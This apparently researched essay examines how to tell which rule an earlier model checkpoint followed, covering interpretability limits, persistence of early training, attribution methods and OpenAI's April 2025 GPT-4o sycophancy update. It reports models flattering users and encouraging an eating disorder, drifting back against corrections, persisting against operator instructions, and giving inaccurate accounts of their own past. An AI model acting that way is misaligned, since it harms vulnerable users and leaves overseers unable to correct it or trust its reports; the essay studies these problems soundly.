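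The mapping leaves even more room for error. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, which can rotate the space of activations but not bend it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a limit, any procedure for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations and that each layer can be set to produce any possible output. A complicated enough map can then sort the activations into whatever steps the procedure requires.

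The theorem concerns different procedures for the same task, so it doesn't imply that one could match the receipt rule to a network that performs the amount rule. But the team's experiments went beyond the theorem. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The team tested a procedure that checks the order of the names and then picks the one that fits.

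Pythia-410M, a language model with public checkpoints, starts to get these sentences right only around training step 3,000. Using a powerful map, Sutter and colleagues matched the procedure to the model almost perfectly at every step, even before training, when its parameters were random. Someone who relied on that map would conclude that the model had been following the procedure from the start. But the map is itself a trained network that can compute the answer and insert activations that make the model produce it, so the close match is weak evidence of what the model does unaided.

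One reply is to allow only linear maps. In the same experiment, linear maps came close to a perfect match only for the fully trained model, and their success roughly followed the model's own performance, which is what we should expect from a measure of when a model acquired a procedure. But networks seem to encode some information in non-linear ways, so the receipt rule could still be in A even if a linear map fails to find it.

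Another reply is to prefer the simplest explanation that works. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this will pick out just one, and ask whether anyone should reject a quite different explanation because it uses one more neuron. However, comparing checkpoints may not require a single explanation. As Pythia-410M learned the task, simpler maps could achieve a perfect match. The simplest map that works at each checkpoint could therefore indicate how far the procedure has developed, even if nobody can say exactly how simple a map has to be.

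The most useful test of an explanation is whether it predicts something new. Sutter and colleagues point out that the perfect map in their proof is an extreme case of overfitting and may not be learnable from a limited number of examples. But when they tested their own maps on examples held back from training, the powerful ones still did well. So the new examples should probably differ in kind from the old ones. If the developers fit a map for the receipt rule on ordinary requests, they should test it on requests that have an order number but no receipt. Because the rules give different answers on those requests, the developers can also check the evidence from A's internals against its behavior.

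Méloux and colleagues also consider a more relaxed view that accepts several explanations as long as they help people predict and control the network. That would be enough for a shop that wants to know which customers A turned away, but not for someone who wants to know why, if the explanations give different reasons.

### Information that makes no difference

A network can also contain information that it doesn't use. Barez and colleagues advise care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network. Researchers often look for information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a fact from a model's activations. Even if A decided by the amount, a probe could probably detect from A's activations whether a request came with a receipt, since A has just read the request.

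Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, measured how much of a model's activations its predictions depend on. They studied eight checkpoints from each of seven language models. At each checkpoint, they broke the activations into components, gave every component a weight between 0 and 1, rebuilt the activations from the weighted components and ran the rest of the model on the result.

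The researchers kept 73.0% of the possible total weight when they chose the weights to preserve the activations themselves, but only 6.6% when they chose them to preserve the model's predictions. In the second case, the model's accuracy fell by just 0.80 percentage points, even though the rebuilt activations were hardly closer to the originals than if the researchers had replaced each one with its average. Much of the variation in the activations apparently had little effect on the model's next-word predictions.

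The study doesn't date the moment when a model starts to use a concept, though its title suggests that this is possible. Bernas and colleagues say they did not estimate when a concept first becomes sufficient or follow individual components from one checkpoint to the next. Their "concepts" are mathematical components that need not mean anything to a person. So the method can show that a small part of A is enough to preserve A's decisions, but that wouldn't show that the part stands for receipts.

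Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, compared what a probe could read with what a model answered. Each prompt listed several names with a task for each, added some distracting words, and asked for one person's task. They tested checkpoints of an Olmo 3 model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning on code. With ten names, the model's accuracy fell from 0.590 to 0.510 over 2,400 steps, while the probe's results showed no trend.

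These results don't establish that the model kept the information and stopped using it. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that the lack of a detected trend doesn't prove that the information stayed constant. The fall in accuracy is also modest, from 177 right answers in 300 trials to 153, which is close to what chance might produce between two separate sets of trials. In another comparison during training on code, a probe that Ravulapalli and Chadha refitted at each checkpoint got worse, from 0.864 to 0.792.

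The score of a probe fitted to the base model and never refitted fell further, to 0.714, so a probe can evidently go out of date as the model changes. A probe trained on the current model may likewise fit the older checkpoint A poorly, and developers who use one could wrongly conclude that A lacks the information.

Ravulapalli and Chadha also give a small mathematical example of a model that has information but doesn't act on it. In a version adapted to refunds, the model gives "approve" a score of 0 for every request, and gives "refuse" a score of −2 if there is a receipt and −1 if there isn't. Anyone who sees the scores can tell which requests had receipts. But if the model always picks the option with the higher score, it approves every request, with or without a receipt.

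If the model samples its answers instead, it refuses about 12% of requests with a receipt and 27% of those without one, so the receipt matters a little.

Information that never affects A's decisions can't be part of the rule it tracks, even if a probe can read it easily. Such information may still help explain how a model responds to later corrections. A model that already distinguishes requests with receipts from those without might learn the receipt rule from very few corrections, even if it wasn't following that rule before. Ravulapalli and Chadha found results consistent with this in another model, OLMo 2 7B. A probe could read the right task from the base model 78.7% of the time, although the model got 194 of 400 wrong. After imitation training, the model's errors fell to 58 and the probe's accuracy rose to 95.3%, so the training may have added information as well as teaching the model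 to use what it already had.

The adding network at step 8,000, by contrast, was already using the general procedure, at least for the training pairs.

### Kripke's broken machine

Kripke considered whether a machine could answer his sceptic. Jones might build a machine that adds and say that by "plus" he means whatever function it computes. Kripke objected that a real machine, like Jones, can handle only finitely many sums, and that it can break down, as when a wire melts or a gear slips. If the machine gives 5 for 68 + 57, we can call this a breakdown only if we know which function it was supposed to compute. Kripke thought this depends on the designer's intentions. A designer who wanted quus would say the machine was working correctly. Someone who examined only its physical state could not tell whether it had broken down.

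Finiteness causes no trouble for the adding network, because it accepts only 12,769 pairs and anyone can run them all.

The argument from breakdowns is harder to answer, though some breakdowns are easy to identify. If a memory fault changes one of A's parameters during a run, the developers can find it by comparing the running copy with the saved file. Identifying the fault this way relies on their intention to run that file, as Kripke would point out, but not on any view about refunds.

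It is less clear what would count as a breakdown in the procedure that training produced, because nobody designed it. Nanda and colleagues chose the task, the data and the amount of weight decay, but nobody chose the five frequencies. They wanted the network to add throughout training. If that intention determined which function the network computed, then the network was an adding machine from the start and malfunctioned on most new pairs for roughly the first 10,000 steps. Their intention is a reasonable standard for marking the network's answers. But it doesn't distinguish step 1,000 from step 8,000, although measurements show that the network was using the five frequencies at step 8,000 and not at step 1,000.

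Examining the mechanism can also show that some errors come from following a procedure rather than from a breakdown in it. When Zhong and colleagues left the constant-attention network with only one circle, it failed at particular distances between the two numbers. The pizza procedure should fail at exactly those distances when it has only one circle, so the procedure itself produces these errors, regardless of what anyone intended.

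Kripke's argument still applies when we call the memorised answers at step 8,000 "noise", because nothing in the checkpoint labels one part as the rule and the other as a disturbance. Calling them noise assumes that the network was carrying out the general procedure and that the memorised answers interfered with it. We are inclined to assume this because the general procedure is what remained after further training. If that training had instead kept the memorised answers and gradually removed the circles, someone looking back might have called the circles noise.

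The developers could face the same choice with A. Suppose it approves 92 of 100 expensive requests with a receipt, and they trace all eight refusals to a second circuit that reacts to the word "television". They could say that A follows the receipt rule and the second circuit interferes, or that A's rule makes an exception for televisions. Both descriptions predict the same decisions on every request, so further study of A's circuits would not help the developers choose between them.

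## What can be recovered when the earlier version is gone?

Testing A on new requests or examining its circuits requires A's file, which outsiders rarely have. A customer whom A turned away in May can usually talk only to the version that runs today. A researcher may also have some of A's old answers and perhaps part of its training record. Suppose the shop deleted A in July, after correcting A's successors towards the receipt rule. The deletion doesn't change which rule, if any, A tracked in May, but people now have to infer it from the remaining evidence.

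### Traces in the current model

The current model was developed from A, so it may retain traces of A's training. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that language models tend to drift back towards their pretrained behaviour when developers train them further, a tendency they call elasticity.

One experiment split a set of examples into three equal parts and trained a model by imitation on each part in turn, saving a version after each. Earlier versions were then trained on the answers of later ones, and later versions on the answers of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three sets of examples. Some of the gaps were large (0.1589 against 0.2018) and some tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). The two directions used different answers as targets, so part of the gap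 may come from how predictable those answers were.

In another experiment they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The models with more positive training wrote more positive text at first, but a few negative reviews made them lose it faster. The fall then slowed, which Ji and colleagues take as a sign that the models were close to their pretrained state again. They explain this by the amount of data. In their theory, further training disturbs what a model learned from each body of text in inverse proportion to its size:

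shift in the model's fit to a dataset ∝ 1 / size of the dataset

According to Ji and colleagues' theory, if the pretraining text is 10,000 times larger than the feedback, further training should disturb the effects of the feedback 10,000 times more than those of pretraining. They derived this by assuming a particular statistical distribution for the data, and they did not test the theory across a model's whole training.

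Even if the theory is right, the model would drift toward the base model rather than stop at A. Suppose a researcher trains the current refund model on unrelated text and it starts to refuse $250 requests with receipts. A may have refused them too, or the refusals may come from the base model and have been absent in A. The researcher could check how the base model treats such requests, if it is public, but that would not recover A, which came between the base model and the current one.

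A more direct test would take many models whose early training is known and check whether it can be inferred from their final behaviour. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides data for such a test. Liu, Xu and colleagues used survey questions on which most American Democrats give one answer and most Republicans another. They trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model by imitation on answers that were all Republican, half and half, or all Democratic. Of the questions where the three resulting models gave either party's answer, they gave the Democratic one on 0%, 51% and 98% respectively. Each model was then trained for one or two more stages, with 0% to 100% Democratic answers in the last stage, which produced 297 final checkpoints. The table counts these checkpoints by their preference after the first stage and at the end. "Neutral" means a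 score between 40% and 60%.

| After the first stage | Finally Republican | Finally neutral | Finally Democratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | 66 | 13 | 20 |
| Neutral | 44 | 9 | 46 |
| Democratic | 22 | 14 | 63 |

The final preference matched the first in 138 of the 297 cases. If the final model was Republican, guessing that it had also been Republican after the first stage was right half the time (66 of 132). A blind guess among the three options would be right a third of the time. These odds depend on the design, which gave each starting point the same number of successors and covered every mixture evenly. The odds would be different if a developer always corrected in one direction.

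How much of the first stage survived depended heavily on the method used in the second. After a second round of imitation, the final preference matched the latest mixture regardless of the starting point, so the first stage could not be inferred from it. After reinforcement learning, the model that started out preferring Republican answers kept that preference under all eleven mixtures, even when only Democratic answers were rewarded. In this method, the model writes eight answers to each question, and training reinforces those that score above the average of the eight. The preference probably survived because when all eight answers pick the Republican option, they receive about the same reward, which leaves almost nothing to reinforce.

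The strength of a preference is no better a guide. A model trained by imitation on a 60% Democratic mixture scored 72%, while another scored 74% after a longer training process that ended with an 80% mixture.

Models with the same final preference can still react differently when someone tries to change it. Liu and colleagues measured how often a model switched to the other party's answers under several kinds of pressure. These are the results for models that ended up Democratic after three stages of training.

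| After the first stage | Models | Switched when told to give the other party's answer | Switched after training on 40 opposing examples | Switched when the last stage's changes were halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 43 | 11% | 28% | 6% |
| Neutral | 31 | 54% | 41% | 8% |
| Republican | 12 | 6% | 83% | 57% |

So the first stage can leave a mark that ordinary answers don't show. But the groups also differ in their later training, since a model that began Republican needed heavily Democratic data later to end up in this table, so the differences between groups reflect the whole training history. An investigator would need reference models of the same kind with known histories to infer an unfamiliar model's history from such reactions. Halving the last stage's changes also requires the version from just before that stage, which outsiders seldom have.

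A trace can also come from a different model. Liu and colleagues had Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning models answer 5,000 ordinary questions, such as school maths problems, and trained smaller models to reproduce the answers. The smaller models picked up some of the political leaning, although none of the questions were about opinions. If the shop trained its current model partly on another company's outputs, a leaning towards receipts might have nothing to do with A.

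### Rules that a model learns quickly

The shop's training record might show that A's successors were approving nearly every expensive request with a receipt after only five of the 25 corrections. Such fast learning alone wouldn't show that A had nearly learned the receipt rule already, because the rule may be easy to learn, or the base model may have read thousands of refund policies that mention receipts. Large updates would also speed up learning. Reinikainen's worry that a test might create the disposition it is meant to detect is much stronger here, because corrections are training.

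To separate revealing a rule from creating one, developers need opposite corrections. They would take copies of the model and train half towards receipts and half towards amounts, on the same requests with opposite rewards. They would do the same with a control, a model that treats these requests the same way but has had an equal amount of unrelated feedback in place of the history in question. Each arrangement needs several random seeds, since a single run can be fast by luck. The result to look at is

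head start = (updates to learn amounts − updates to learn receipts) in the tested model − the same difference in the control

Suppose the tested model needs 10 updates to learn the receipt rule and 30 to learn the amount rule, while the control needs 25 and 30. Both models learn the receipt rule faster, the tested model by 20 updates and the control by 5. The tested model's history accounts for the 15-update difference between those gaps.

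The shop can't run this on A any more, but it could run it on the oldest version it still has. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) came close to the full design in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. They trained models on positive film reviews, then on negative ones until the models' writing was about as positive as it had been at the start, and then on positive reviews again. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the models turned positive in the third, though all had similar scores when it began. The same pattern appeared when they swapped the positive and negative reviews, and when they used safe and unsafe answers or good and bad advice instead, over three random seeds.

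In the third stage of these experiments, the models only relearned what they had learned in the first. A longer first stage may have made them quicker to learn anything about film reviews. Only retraining the same models in the opposite direction would show whether it did, and the experiments did not include that comparison.

Huang and colleagues also found traces of the first training stage in the models whose behaviour had returned to normal. In one run with Gemma 2 2B, the average log-probability per token of the positive reviews was −3.000 for the base model, −2.893 for a model with 128 steps of positive training before the reversal, and −2.874 for one with 1,024 steps. Most of that rise could come from training on film reviews of any kind, since the reversal also used film reviews. The difference between the shorter and longer first stages was only 0.019, but it was the same size in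 all three runs.

Their theory explains how two models can behave alike by one measure and learn at different speeds. Suppose that a model has four possible replies to a request: "Approved, thank you for the receipt", "Approved", and two refusals. Model X gives each a probability of 25%. Model Y gives them 45%, 5%, 25% and 25%. Both approve half the time. Now train both on the reply that mentions the receipt. In the simplest version of the theory, one small update changes the approval rate a by about

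η · a(1 − a) · (average push on approvals − average push on refusals)

The push on a reply is its target probability (1 for the trained reply, 0 for the rest) minus its current probability, and each average gives more weight to likelier replies. X's approval rate therefore rises by η · 0.25 · (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.125η, and Y's rises by η · 0.25 · (0.49 + 0.25) = 0.185η. Y's rises almost one and a half times as fast because Y was already more likely to use the wording that the training rewards.

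X and Y already differed before the update, and anyone who compared their wording as well as their decisions could have found the difference. But Y was no more likely than X to approve the request. Similarly, Huang and colleagues' models quickly relearned to write positively after they had stopped doing so. Fast learning is therefore better evidence of a model's earlier training than of the rule it was following when the corrections began.

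Slow learning and quick forgetting are also hard to interpret. When Huang and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests with one fixed sentence, the models lost the habit faster than equally safe models that had learned varied refusals. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) reports that some trained decisions persist despite a legitimate operator's instructions, and that further fine-tuning sometimes makes this worse.

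### Old answers and the rewards they earned

A's saved answers are the most direct evidence of which rule it followed. If the shop kept every decision from May, the records might include 30 cases on which the possible rules give different answers, such as requests for over $100 with a receipt.

Outsiders usually see only a selection of A's old answers. Suppose A handled 1,000 such requests and refused 80. If everyone it refused complained and 1% of the others wrote to say thank you, a consumer group would have records of about 80 refusals and 9 approvals. It would conclude that A nearly always refused these requests, even though A approved 92% of them. Old answers can also be misleading without their context, because a refusal might have followed a temporary instruction in the prompt that a screenshot would leave out.

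A developer may also have saved the model's answers at several points in training, along with the rewards they earned. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, use such a series to work out what the training was rewarding. Their method, Obj-Disco, builds up a short list of objectives in plain English:

1. It finds the prompts where the objectives on the list so far explain the rewards worst.
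2. It shows a language model how the answers to those prompts changed from one checkpoint to the next, and asks for a description of the trend.
3. It scores the answers by each proposed description and keeps the one that most reduces the unexplained part of the reward.
4. Other language models check that the description is clear enough to score answers by, and a statistical test checks that the scores follow a regular trend over training.

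The method repeats these steps until the list reaches the length the user chose. For the shop, the result might be 0.7 × "approves requests that have a receipt" + 0.3 × "explains the decision politely".

When Chen and colleagues planted known objectives in the rewards, the method modelled over 90% of the behaviour those objectives produced. It did about as well on popular open reward models. In studies with human participants, the objectives it identified accounted for the final model's behaviour better than those from competing methods. It also identified an unwanted objective in a safety reward that had made a model more permissive about illegal acts.

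The method assumes that someone still has the checkpoints and can score answers with the reward. Saved answers and scores might be enough, but then the method could not collect new answers where the explanation is weak. It also recovers only what the training rewarded, and the rewards in A's log fit a rule about receipts and a rule about amounts equally well. The language model that writes the descriptions may mention either one. If expensive requests with receipts are rare, a description could also fit more than 90% of the rewards and still be wrong about those requests.

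### Tracing a decision to its training data

If the feedback log survives, an investigator could try to find out which items in it led A to refuse a particular request. Researchers call this training-data attribution, and Barez and colleagues survey several families of methods for it. The simplest, used in the tool OLMoTrace, looks for stretches of a model's output that occur word for word in its training data. A match shows where a phrase may have come from, but not why the model refused a refund.

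Other methods estimate influence from gradients. In the simple reinforcement update, an item of feedback moves the parameters by η · r · ∇ log p(y | x). The effect on the log-probability of some other decision, y′ in response to x′, is then approximately

η · r · ∇ log p(y | x) · ∇ log p(y′ | x′)

where the dot between the gradients is a product that is positive when they point in similar directions. If the reward is 1, η is 0.01 and the product of the gradients is 30, the log-probability rises by 0.3, which takes a probability of 40% to about 54%. A method called TracIn adds up such estimates over the course of training. But gradients depend on the parameters at the time, so it needs checkpoints from along the way. If A and its predecessors are gone, the investigator can only compute the gradients on the current model, which may react quite differently to the same feedback.

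The surest way to learn what an item did is to change it and train again. Leaving out each of the 1,000 items in turn takes 1,000 training runs, or 5,000 with five random seeds each. Items can also matter in combination, and there are 499,500 pairs to test. Testing a whole group takes far fewer runs. To find out whether the 600 approvals taught A to go by receipts, the developers could add a few distinguishing cases to the log, train ten models with them and ten without, and compare the results. Most outsiders can't do even 20 runs if each has to repeat pretraining, but they can start from a public base model and repeat only the later stages.

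Retraining on the unchanged log might even recreate A. With the same starting parameters, data order, code and random seeds, a rerun should make the same updates. But computers that split the work among many chips may add numbers in a different order, and the rounding differences can grow over thousands of updates. If the shop recorded a digital fingerprint of A's file, it can check whether the rerun reproduced A exactly.

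Otherwise the reruns are different models trained the same way as A, and how much they reveal about A depends on how far they agree. If 48 of 50 reruns follow the amount rule, A very probably did too. If only 26 do, the training record is almost no help in working out which rule A followed. Such a split can happen, since Qin and colleagues' small grammar models settled on opposite rules under different random seeds.

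### Asking the model what it used to do

The current model has no memory of how refunds were decided in May, unless somebody has put A's decisions into its training data or its prompt. It is easy to ask the model anyway, but its answer would draw on parameters that the corrections towards receipts have since changed. After those corrections, we would expect it to write "I have always gone by receipts" whatever A did.

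A model's account of even its current behavior can be wrong. When Barman and colleagues had Qwen3-32B write down its addition steps, the steps often contained mistakes even when the answers were right. A model's report about an earlier version of itself can be wrong in the same way, and the later training may also have changed what the model can report.

The developers can test such reports with the branching pair by asking the final model of each history how checkpoint A treated $250 requests with a receipt. Since A is the same file in both histories, the two models should give the same answer. If each describes its own current rule, neither is reporting on A. Liu and colleagues' 297 checkpoints would suit a larger version of this test, because the preference after the first stage was recorded for each of them. The questions would have to be neutral, because a model that tends to agree with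 the user will confirm whichever earlier rule the question suggests.

Until a model passes tests like these, its account of its past is best used as a source of ideas. If the account mentions order numbers, the investigator can look for order numbers in A's old decisions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

These limits applied to an update of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In one of the examples users posted, recounted in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. OpenAI began replacing the update with an earlier version on 28 April.

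OpenAI explained the update twice. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the day after the withdrawal began, described it as an attempt to improve the model's default personality and blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. A longer post on 2 May, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, disclosed that the update had added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and that the changes had weakened the influence of the primary reward signal. In a passage quoted in techyes' *Openai chatgpt sycophancy update what went wrong*, OpenAI also said that its efforts to make better use of "user feedback, memory, and fresher data" may together have made the model more sycophantic.

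OpenAI's offline evaluations before the release had not caught the problem, and trials in which some users got the new version had gone well, though a few expert testers had found the model slightly "off". The trial results fit the explanation about short-term feedback, since people who like being flattered will probably favor a flattering model both in trials and when they click thumbs-up. But they don't show how much the feedback buttons contributed. To measure that, OpenAI would have to train the update again from the same starting point, leaving out only the button signal, and repeat both versions with several random seeds.

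The withdrawal removed every change at once, so it could only show that the problem lay somewhere in the update, not which change caused it. It also did not show that the earlier version was free of sycophancy. The techyes article mentions a Rolling Stone report about people whose chatbots had encouraged their religious delusions, and some of those cases predated the update. Perhaps the update strengthened a tendency that GPT-4o already had. To find out, someone would have to give both versions the same conversations.

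The withdrawal also didn't show anyone which rule the flattering version had been following. It might have tended to praise whatever the user wrote, or to write whatever would earn a thumbs-up. If a novelist asked for harsh criticism and meant it, the first rule would predict praise, while the second would predict a harsh review that the novelist would be glad to have. The saved conversations that spread online were mostly the embarrassing ones, where both rules predict flattery.

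OpenAI could presumably still run the withdrawn version on such a case, if it kept the file. Outsiders could not, because they had only used GPT-4o through OpenAI's services. Willison, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, notes that ChatGPT's GPT-4o had been through five major updates since its launch, so an old conversation labelled "GPT-4o" needs a date before it is evidence about a particular version.

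### Records that would let others check

Developers could make most of these questions answerable by keeping a few records and letting others see them.

| Record | What others could do with it |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints, with dates and fingerprints | Give an earlier version new requests, and confirm that it is the right file |
| Training data in the order the model met it | See which feedback came before a checkpoint, and repeat the training |
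| Every version of the reward model | Score old answers as the training scored them at the time |
| Instructions to reviewers, and their reasons in hard cases | Tell whether the trainers already had a rule in mind |
| Random seeds, code and settings | Attempt an exact rerun, and measure how much results vary without one |
| Dated answers with their full prompts | Check a rerun or a reconstruction against what the model really did |

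Some developers already publish much of this. Many studies of earlier versions use Olmo 3 because its intermediate checkpoints are public. The developers of TinyLlama, a small open model, released versions from several points in pretraining, and Ji and colleagues used those from 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens to show that elasticity grows with the amount of pretraining. Liu and colleagues have published their code and data online and promise to release the stored outputs behind every number they report. OpenAI publishes dated versions of its Model Spec and named the signals it suspected in its two posts on GPT-4o, but readers of those posts could not rerun the update or score an answer with the rewards OpenAI had used.

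Companies have commercial reasons to keep model files private, and publishing the files of a dangerous model could do harm. A fingerprint reveals almost nothing about the file it was made from. If a developer published one for every version it released, it could later show the file to a court or an auditor, who could confirm that it was the version customers used in May.
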